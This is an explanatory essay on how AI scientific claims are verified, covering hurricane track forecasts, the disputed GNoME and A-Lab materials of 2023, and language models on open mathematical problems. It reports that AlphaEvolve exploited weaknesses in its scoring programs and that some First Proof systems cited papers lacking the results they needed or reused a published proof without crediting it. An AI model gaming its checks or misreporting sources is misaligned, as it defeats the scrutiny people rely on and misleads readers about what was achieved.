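Weather forecasters also have a standing blind test, because nobody knows beforehand where a storm will go. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours during a storm, for up to five days ahead. After each season it calculates how far each forecast was from the storm's actual position, and does the same for the computer models its forecasters consult. It began using AI models in its live forecasts in the 2025 season. Google DeepMind developed one of them with the center's scientists. Traditional models start from current conditions and solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. DeepMind's model starts from the same conditions but uses patterns learned from past weather.

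*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. The table shows average errors in nautical miles for the official forecast, DeepMind's model and the GFS, the US government's main physics-based global model.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: GFS | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: GFS |
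| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 46.0 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 78.2 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 159.1 |

Some seasons have easier storms than others, so the center also compares each error with that of a simple baseline, which uses only the storm's recent movement and the habits of past storms. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error:

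skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For Atlantic forecasts three days ahead, the baseline's error was 293.5 nautical miles. The official forecast had a skill of 72 per cent relative to that baseline, and DeepMind's model had a skill of 77 per cent.

The center was a little reluctant to say how well the model had done. Cangialosi and colleagues describe its Atlantic lead as slight, although its errors were 15 to 18 per cent smaller than the official ones at every interval from one to three days. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said that the official forecast was more skilful than any individual model. This was a fair summary of earlier seasons, but according to the center's own tables, DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the official forecast in 2025 at seven of the eight intervals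 in the Atlantic and six of the eight in the eastern Pacific. The official forecasters also had an advantage, because they could look at the model's output before issuing their own forecasts.

Hogsett had a better argument when he said that the center did not judge a model by a single storm. DeepMind's model had attracted attention in August 2025 with the best forecasts of Hurricane Erin for the first three days. If a dozen equally good models forecast a storm, one of them has to come first, and its developer can advertise the success. The chance that the same model also comes first on the next two storms by luck is 1 in 144. Repeated scoring can therefore separate skill from luck, which one demonstration cannot do. Because the test is public and its rules are fixed, developers also cannot pick favorable cases or leave out their failures. CASP's long record of failures helped make AlphaFold's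 scores so convincing, because everyone knew how well good groups had done on the same kind of test. Materials scientists had no such test when AI groups announced new compounds in 2023. Mathematicians have since tried something similar with First Proof.

Such a test needs a supply of new problems whose answers will soon be known and do not depend on the contestants. Storms provide these problems, but some seasons have few. In 2026 the Atlantic had only ten named storms, one of which became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so most of the evidence that year came from the Pacific. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that across both oceans, up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30 per cent smaller than those of the official forecasts. In October the model correctly predicted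 that Hurricane Isaias would move towards the Florida Panhandle, while the physics-based models pointed to a landfall further west. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, found that DeepMind's model was still more accurate than the official track forecasts for the season as a whole.

Scoring several quantities separately also keeps a good result on one from being credited to another. In 2026, DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength. The AI model from the European weather centre predicted tracks well in 2025 but predicted strength worse than the simple baseline, and its developers introduced a correction the following August.

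Forecasters rely on these models without knowing why they work. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that this "makes us a little uncomfortable". Forecasters also still see a role for themselves in smoothing out sudden changes in the models' predictions. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts swung from one update to the next. The official forecast moved steadily east, which is easier to use when deciding whether to evacuate an island.

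## The disputed new materials of 2023

On 29 November 2023 *Nature* published two papers about inorganic crystals, the solids that make up most ceramics, semiconductors and battery electrodes. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind reported that their program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which they called stable. In the other paper, a group in Berkeley reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Within six weeks, chemists were arguing that none of the 41 was new. In a 2026 correction, the Berkeley group withdrew the claim that the compounds were new to science but stood by most of the syntheses.

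### Stability by calculation

A compound is stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by rearranging themselves into other compounds. Suppose that elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements, and that someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. The same atoms could form a mixture of AB and leftover A, with half the atoms in each. The energy of the mixture would be

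½ × (−1.0) + ½ × 0 = −0.5 eV per atom.

If the calculated energy of A₃B is −0.4, the compound should break up into the mixture. If the energy is −0.6, the compound should be stable, and later proposals will have to compete with it. The lowest energies available at each composition form a boundary called the convex hull.

DeepMind's neural network estimated the energies of candidate crystals, and a slower quantum-mechanical calculation then checked the promising ones. DeepMind added the results to the network's training data, according to *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery*, Graphcore Research's summary of the paper. The search started from 48,000 known stable crystals. It found 2.2 million structures calculated to be stable relative to known materials, and about 380,000 remained stable when also compared with the other new structures. Merchant and colleagues called this "an order-of-magnitude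 expansion in stable materials known to humanity". DeepMind titled its announcement *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023). According to the review *From prediction to realization*, laboratories had made only several hundred of the structures at the time of publication.

The calculations describe a crystal at absolute zero, with every atom in a fixed position. In many real compounds, two similar elements share the same set of positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. The standard calculation cannot place a fraction of an atom in a position, so it gives each element its own positions. A database built this way can list an ordered version of a compound that chemists already know in its disordered form.

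### Seventeen days in Berkeley

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, took their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's calculations. They wanted compounds that the database marked as "theoretical" and that were no more than 0.01 eV per atom above the hull. Removing compositions that appeared in two collections of published work left 432 candidates. They kept the 146 that should survive in air and chose 58 of these with readily available ingredients.

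For each target, a program trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of starting powders, and another suggested a temperature. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine for eight minutes. If less than half of the product was the target, a further program proposed new recipes, avoiding reactions that had stalled earlier attempts. A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and by the group's own count about 30 per cent worked. Even its critics found the automation impressive.

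Critics objected to how the A-Lab group had interpreted the X-ray patterns. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at angles that depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms, so a powder produces a characteristic series of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, a researcher calculates the pattern a proposed mixture of compounds would produce, then adjusts the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A-Lab used a neural network to guess which compounds were present and a second program to do the refinement. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained the second program on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and rewarded it for reducing the mismatch. But a small mismatch does not prove that a structure is right, because a different structure may fit equally well.

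### A missing peak

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) went through all 43 compounds the Berkeley group had counted as made, including two that had needed human help. The critics, chemists at Princeton and University College London, posted a first version of their paper on 8 January 2024.

One of the 43 was Mg₃NiO₄. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the crystal structure of table salt and can mix in any proportion. The Materials Project had predicted an ordered version in which nickel occupies a fixed quarter of the metal positions.

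The repeating unit of magnesium oxide is 4.214 ångströms wide and that of nickel oxide is 4.172. The width of a mixture changes roughly in proportion to its composition. A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, so the share of nickel was about

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26.

The ingredients had therefore combined in the intended proportion of three to one. An X-ray peak at about 21.1° would show that they were also ordered. In the ordered crystal, layers whose metal atoms are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers whose metal atoms are all magnesium. The two kinds of layer scatter X-rays differently, so their waves do not quite cancel at that angle, and a peak appears. In a random mixture, the layers are the same on average, so the waves cancel and there is no peak.

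A-Lab's pattern had no such peak, and the structure file the Berkeley group published with its paper described the random mixture. The critics concluded that the sample belonged to a series of mixtures chemists had studied for years. The Berkeley supplement now cites a 1992 paper on that series.

Heat favours the random version. At 1,000 °C, random mixing lowers the free energy of Mg₃NiO₄ by

0.110 × −(¾ ln ¾ + ¼ ln ¼) ≈ 0.062 eV

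per metal atom, where 0.110 eV is the temperature multiplied by Boltzmann's constant. Half the atoms are oxygen, so this comes to 0.031 eV per atom, about three times the margin that the Berkeley group allowed when it chose its targets. The ordered crystal would need an energy advantage bigger than that to form in the furnace, and a calculation at absolute zero leaves the effect out.

Other cases were less clear. In MgTi₂NiO₆, ordering changes only the heights of the peaks, and only slightly. Leeman and colleagues could fit the pattern adequately with a known disordered compound and a little nickel oxide. This did not prove that the sample was disordered, but they argued that anyone who announces a new compound must show that known ones cannot explain the data. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, A-Lab's scans started at 10° and so missed the decisive peak, which would have been at 9.3°. Five more of the compounds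 were relatives of the pigment Naples Yellow, and chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

The Berkeley group had reported that the target made up more than half of the sample in 36 of the 43 cases. Leeman and colleagues found no evidence for the predicted ordering in 24 of these 36, and very poor fits in 18. In eight, the Berkeley group had fitted the pattern with a structure other than the predicted one. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They accepted that three of the 58 targets had formed as predicted, but others had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

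The critics had to get their data by converting the published graphs back into numbers, and they did not call their own fits definitive. Some of their identifications could therefore be wrong. Such errors would do less to weaken their main argument, that the Berkeley group had not shown the predicted ordering.

### Novel, credible and useful

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined GNoME's predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They consider a chemical compound a material only once it proves useful, so they asked whether the predicted compounds were new, whether anyone could make them, and whether there was any sign of a use. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

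They began with the first 250 entries in a small public selection. One, TbSmF₃₀, had far more fluorine than its metals could bind and contained whole fluorine molecules, which no known fluoride does. Many others assigned chemically almost identical rare-earth metals to separate positions in the crystal. The three rare earths in TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, for example, would almost certainly mix at random. Its twelve rare-earth atoms for every four of cobalt then reduce to a ratio of three to one, which places it in a family chemists have long known.

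The full list of 384,870 structures showed the same pattern. Giving similar atoms separate positions makes a crystal less symmetrical. About 10 per cent of the predicted structures had no symmetry beyond the repetition of the unit. Among known crystals, the figure is below 2 per cent, according to the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts.

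Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and matched each to a known structure, usually a more symmetrical one. Ten is a small sample, and a new compound can have a known structure. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) gives figures more favourable to DeepMind. Of 5,000 structures the company released, only 3.6 per cent use a set of elements found in any compound added to the main crystal database since 1980. But 77 per cent have a familiar ratio of atoms, such as one to one to one. The two findings are compatible, since adding a third rare earth to a compound that contains two produces a new set of elements without much new chemistry. It is also unclear how DeepMind chose the 5,000.

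*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) reports a screening of GNoME's structures that suggests the problem is widespread. Of the four-element structures that a program rated as makeable, 81 per cent contained at least three metals, compared with 23 per cent of those that people have made. Most of these multi-metal structures included two metals of similar size, which are the ones likely to mix.

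GNoME's predictions may still be useful as a list of suggestions. Cheetham and Seshadri called the work an exciting advance and were impressed that it could find new compositions within a complicated alloy structure. They objected to describing the list as 380,000 new materials when most of the entries had passed only an energy calculation. DeepMind largely kept its description. In slides from October 2024, Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, still advertised more than 400,000 "new stable inorganic materials".

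### The reply and the correction

The Berkeley group soon conceded that A-Lab did not match the standards of human chemists, but said it offered "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". Leeman and colleagues replied that the X-ray data did not prove even that. The group also said that the compounds had been new to A-Lab. Its recipe programs had indeed not been trained on them, but few readers would have understood "novel materials" in the original title that way.

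*Nature* changed "novel" to "inorganic" in the paper's title when it published the *Author Correction* in 2026. Szymanski and colleagues wrote in the correction that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They refitted the patterns of the other 40 by hand, and new referees checked the refits. In 36 cases they could get a satisfactory fit only by including the target, and they classed the other four as inconclusive. The corrected score was 36 out of 57.

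These 36 differ from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues had analysed, and the two groups counted different things. The Berkeley group counts a target as made if a partly disordered version of it forms, so it counts Mg₃NiO₄ as a success, one of the two that needed human help. The critics count it as a failure because only the ordered structure would have been new. The Berkeley rule is reasonable for testing whether a robot can follow a given recipe, but it cannot support a claim of discovery. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for most of the targets.

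The original claim still circulates. A summary line in the PubMed Central copy of the article credits A-Lab with 41 novel compounds, and *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review from January 2026, repeats the figure without mentioning the dispute.

### What other laboratories have made

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, 2026). They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and counted a compound as a success only if it formed the predicted ordered structure and nobody had reported it before. The three successes were the platinum compounds GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. A fourth compound formed a new ordered structure, but not the predicted one. In ten cases, the elements mixed on shared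 positions. Most of the rest broke up into other compounds.

Three out of 34 is about 9 per cent, although some of the failures might succeed with a different method. The Florida group did not draw directly on DeepMind's list, so its result is only weak evidence about GNoME. The work also shows how hard it is to establish that a material is new. The group had screened out known compounds using the databases' own labels, but a later search of the literature revealed that three of its targets had been made before.

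Other groups' results vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that one group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all new, by staying within a single well-understood chemical family and calculating the competing compounds for each target. Another attempted 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. A third made seven of 16 database targets, but said that six of those were already known. Microsoft's program MatterGen had the same problem as A-Lab. Juelsholt (2025) recounts in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that MatterGen proposed an ordered compound, TaCr₂O₆, but the sample came out disordered. Chemists had first made the disordered form in 1971.

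Researchers can now easily spot many of these cases in advance. The Florida group used a model that estimates, from the formula alone, how likely the elements are to share positions. The estimated probability was above 50 per cent for nine of the ten compounds that came out disordered, and 20 per cent or less for the three new compounds. Many of the targets that broke up also had low probabilities, so a low probability did not guarantee success.

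### What the referees could have checked

Leeman and colleagues relied largely on the A-Lab paper's own graphs and structure files, together with published records of known compounds. The problem before publication was therefore more a lack of certain checks than a lack of data. The most important missing check was to fit each pattern with the known compounds, including disordered ones, that the same ingredients could form. The corrected paper describes such a comparison, but the Berkeley group made it after publication. The other missing checks were to measure the samples' chemical composition, which several chemical societies require for new compounds, and to compare each compound's structure file with the original prediction.

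Checking 43 compounds this way would have been a lot of work for a few referees, because the compounds belonged to many different families, each with its own literature and typical kinds of disorder. After publication, a chemist who knew one family could check just those compounds. For example, another group worked out the structure of Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, one of A-Lab's claimed successes, and found that it differed from the prediction. GNoME's list was too long for anyone to read, but a referee could have asked for ten random entries or a table of symmetries, which were enough for Cheetham and Seshadri to find the main fault.

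Unlike AlphaFold at CASP, A-Lab had no outside assessor, and its own software determined whether each synthesis had worked. Someone could have tested that software by giving it unlabeled samples of known disordered compounds and counting how many it reported as new.

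## Language models and open problems, October 2025 to August 2026

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that the company's language model GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems, but other people had already solved them. The dispute among mathematicians about novelty resembled the one over A-Lab's compounds. Over the next ten months, language models disproved two famous conjectures, and several leading mathematicians said publicly that they had changed their minds about what machines could do.

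### Ten problems with known solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them as open or solved. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke first wrote about GPT-5's results in a careful post that described ten of the problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems".

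Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, quotes his explanation that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the announcement embarrassing. OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised, and Weil's post disappeared. The Decoder also reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked OpenAI for falling for its own hype.

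Bloom also said that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough". Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), saw literature searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Olson (2025) drew a broader conclusion in a Bloomberg column on 22 October, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, writing that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Weil's post was a good reason to check the company's next announcement closely, but it was little evidence of what the next model could prove.

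After this, anyone who announced a solution had to show that nobody had already published it. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that a proof assistant cannot help with this.

### AlphaEvolve and Erdős problem 728

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, November 2025) studies Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve. Tao was one of the four authors. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write programs that search for mathematical objects. A scoring program, usually written by the user, rates the best object each search program finds, and the language model then rewrites the more successful programs. The group tried 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known answer on 23 and equalled it on 36, so it fell short on the other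 eight.

One of the problems was to find small Kakeya sets. In arithmetic modulo a prime number p, three-dimensional space has only p³ points, and a Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. When p is 5, this comes to 53 of the 125 points. Mathematicians already knew the first two terms, so the improvement was only in the small remainder.

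Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and Google's AlphaProof translated it into Lean. The corresponding proof in four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand. People also had to monitor the scoring programs, because AlphaEvolve exploited their weaknesses. For example, if a scoring program tested only at sample points whether a function was positive, AlphaEvolve could find a function that was negative between those points. Hales and Ferguson had used interval arithmetic to rule out this kind of error.

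Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his group needed a day or two for each. He and his co-authors concluded that AlphaEvolve was good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. It did much better when a specialist in the problem wrote the instructions.

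In January 2026 a language model helped to settle Problem 728 on Bloom's list. The problem concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a + b = n, then a!b! divides n!. Problem 728 asks, roughly, whether a + b can exceed n by more than any chosen multiple of log n while a!b! still divides n!(a + b − n)!, with a and b both sizeable fractions of n but not too close to n. The answer is yes, for infinitely many n.

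*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) gives a day-by-day account. On 4 January, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Harmonic's system Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Members of the Erdős Problems forum had meanwhile decided that Erdős must have meant a different version of the problem. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January. Lean had checked both proofs, but people had to decide which statement counted as Erdős's problem. The paper says only that nobody had found an earlier solution "as of the date of this writing".

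Specialists were interested but not awed. Quanta Magazine wrote in April 2026 that no single AI result so far was a "world-beating breakthrough". Some people concluded that Erdős's problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. Bloom responded on 16 April with a list of the ten best Erdős problems, which included the unit distance problem.

### The unit distance problem

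In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with a spacing of 1 gives almost 2n pairs, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance and each pair involves two points.

One can do better by choosing a longer distance in the grid and then shrinking the whole drawing until that distance is 1. Each inner point has eight neighbours at distance √5, reached by going two steps along one axis and one along the other. It has 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², and 32 at distance √1105.

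Complex numbers explain the doubling. Treat the grid point (x, y) as the number x + yi, where i² = −1. Then x² + y² is (x + yi)(x − yi), and some primes that cannot be factored in whole numbers can be factored in this larger system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor of 5 and one of 13 gives points at distance √65 from the origin:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

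(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Each additional prime of this kind doubles the number of choices. It also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be bigger. With the best balance between the two, Erdős got about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was much higher, at about n^(4/3). He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

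In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), gives a simplified version that uses a single prime, such as 101. In a suitable sequence of increasingly large number systems, that prime splits into f pairs of factors, where f grows without limit, and the number of choices grows exponentially with f. The numbers in each system form a grid in a space of 2f dimensions, and keeping one complex coordinate of each number gives points in the plane.

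Some combinations of factors do not correspond to any number in the system, and the grid might be so sparse that the gain disappears. A 1964 theorem by Golod and Shafarevich supplies number systems in which these losses also grow only like a constant to the power f, and a high enough power of the prime makes the gain larger than the losses.

The rest is short. Suppose there are at most Aᶠ points and that they have on average at least Bᶠ neighbours at distance 1, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. Since n is at most Aᶠ, f is at least log n / log A, and so

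Bᶠ ≥ n^(log B / log A).

The number of pairs is therefore about n^(1 + δ), where δ = log B / log A. In the simplified proof δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but it does not depend on n, so for large enough n the number of pairs exceeds the limit Erdős conjectured.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto checked the proof at OpenAI's request and wrote that he was soon convinced. Eight others contributed to the published remarks. One of them, Victor Wang, thought the checking had gone smoothly because a complete argument fits on a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. By June there were two Lean versions, of 14,831 and about 33,000 lines, according to *Beyond the Library* (2026). Both assume two older theorems about number systems.

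Mathematicians also began to build on the result immediately. Will Sawin, another of the nine, worked out a much better exponent in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Senger (2026) gives the exponent as 1.014114 in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, which he had left unfinished for years and posted on 27 May because of the new interest. Papers such as *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) continued the work in June.

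### Why the result persuaded people

Mathematicians had given this problem plenty of attention. Noga Alon, who had heard Erdős lecture on it many times, believed that every mathematician in the field had thought about it. Bloom had expected AI to solve a couple of problems from his list eventually, but not within about a month. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

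Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved the next morning to learn it was a disproof, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

To make this more precise, he suggested measuring a proof by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to him. Sawin suggested another hint, to use a sequence of number systems of growing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof on a related problem of Erdős.

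Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the mathematicians who wrote the remarks would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together a month earlier to look for one, but she added that nobody had a reason to do so. Her point explains well why the problem stayed open, and it takes little credit away from the model, which looked for a counterexample without being told to.

There is also direct evidence that the construction was hard to find. Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting their size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out. The obvious route is to fix a larger number system and let the grid grow. Sawin explained that this is discouraging because it gives the same result as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that a different system would help. Tsimerman warned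 that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

Bloom was less sure how much people had learned, and gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understood the geometry better. The disproof showed that number theory had more to offer than they had suspected, but it introduced no new geometric tools.

### First Proof

A group of mathematicians set up First Proof to find out how often models succeed on ordinary research questions, which one success on a famous problem does not show. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explained in *First Proof* that it is hard to tell whether a model has solved a problem or found an existing solution, which was the confusion behind the October announcement. They therefore used questions from their own research whose answers they knew but had never put online.

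In February 2026 they published ten such questions and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. In their earlier trials, the best public models had struggled with many of the questions when given one attempt at each. Anyone could take part, and nobody formally graded the answers or checked how much people had helped the models. According to Quanta Magazine, models solved more than half of the questions.

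The second round, reported in June in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), was a proper test. The organisers ran four systems themselves and gave each ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. University teams built the other three, which call public models many times and combine the results. The organisers had already tried the problems on several weaker models, which solved none.

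Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions, with two or three assigned to each. They knew each system only by an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Correcting a mathematical error counted as a minor revision only if the referee was so confident a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction.

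For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that passed. For two more, at least one system produced an approach that might work after major repairs. All four systems failed on Larry Guth's problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes. The best solution was to a problem about random processes that had taken its human authors four to five weeks. One system solved it by a different method that impressed the referees.

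The referees also repeatedly saw systems explain routine steps at length and hurry through difficult ones, or cite papers that did not contain the results they needed. Richard Schwartz had set a variation on his own theorem about paper Möbius bands. Three systems passed by adapting his published proof, and two of them did not cite it, although they used his labels. The organisers wrote that a journal would probably have rejected one of these papers immediately. First Proof passed it because the grade depended mainly on correctness, so the seven papers that passed were not necessarily all publishable.

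ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten attempts cost $117 in total, while the most expensive university system cost $4,799. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in the third round, in October, one university system solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. The two rounds are only roughly comparable because they used different problems.

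In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics and objects that AI companies helped to pay for First Proof and that some of the money went to the referees as research grants. The animal names made it difficult to favour one company, and the organisers published the solutions and the referees' reports, which lets outsiders check the grading. But every referee knew that a machine had written the solutions, so the test cannot show whether specialists would have judged the same work differently if they had thought a person wrote it.

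### The Jacobian conjecture and the zeta function

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found by the company's model Fable. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point in space to a new position calculated from the old coordinates by addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and subtracting x² from the second coordinate undoes it. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map can always be undone if its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

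Fable's map has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. This settles the question in three or more dimensions, but not in two. The counterexample was much easier to check than to discover, as the projective plane that Lam had hoped to find would have been. Weinreich says people can verify it by hand. According to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, somebody had checked it in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

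The example's correctness was no longer in doubt, so mathematicians discussed what it meant. Buzzard called it "a big day". Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said one could check the answer but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao then published an explanation of where the example might have come from, and disclosed that he had used AI to work it out. Weinreich thought this reduced the mathematician to a messenger between machines. But readers who follow Tao's explanation still learn something, whoever thought of it first.

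The zeros of the Riemann zeta function are closely connected with the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part of exactly ½. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros, and in August Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2 per cent.

Even 100 per cent would not have proved the hypothesis, because it could still leave exceptions. For example, 100 per cent of whole numbers are not perfect squares, in the sense that the share of squares falls towards zero as one counts higher, yet there are infinitely many squares. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that this approach offered no route to the full hypothesis. He also said that the problem had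 needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide, and praised Anthropic for crediting earlier work and avoiding hype. A proof of this kind is harder to check than a counterexample because specialists have to follow the whole argument, so it was appropriate for Maynard to be tentative in the first week.

### Announced successes and unreported failures

Tao told Quanta Magazine in the spring of 2026 that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He expanded on this in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay dated 18 August and based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Tao (2026) complains that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often do not disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how much people helped. Wood had made a similar point in May, and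 added that it may often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

Failure rates are rarely published, but *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports one for a DeepMind project that ran a model on many Erdős problems. People graded 200 of the candidate solutions and found 13 (6.5 per cent) "meaningfully correct". A mathematician who received one of these solutions with no other information would have had good reason to expect that it was not meaningfully correct.

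The other 187 do not affect whether the 13 are true, because a proof that specialists have checked is just as good however often the model failed beforehand. Hidden failures do matter for judging how capable a model is, what a solution costs or whether to read the next unchecked claim. For those purposes First Proof is better evidence than the unit distance result, although its problems were less important, because the organisers reported every attempt. The AlphaEvolve group also listed the problems on which it failed. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had tried 650 unsuccessful ideas before it improved the zeta bound, which was useful but does not show how many other problems Claude had tried and failed to solve.

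### Who changed their minds

Ernest Ryu of UCLA was "skeptical but optimistic" when he noticed in the summer of 2025 that language models were improving. In October he tried ChatGPT on a question from 1983 about whether a widely used optimisation method always settles on an answer. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu kept the correct parts and solved a simplified version of the problem after about twelve hours of work over three days. He solved the full version a few days later. He later took leave to work at OpenAI.

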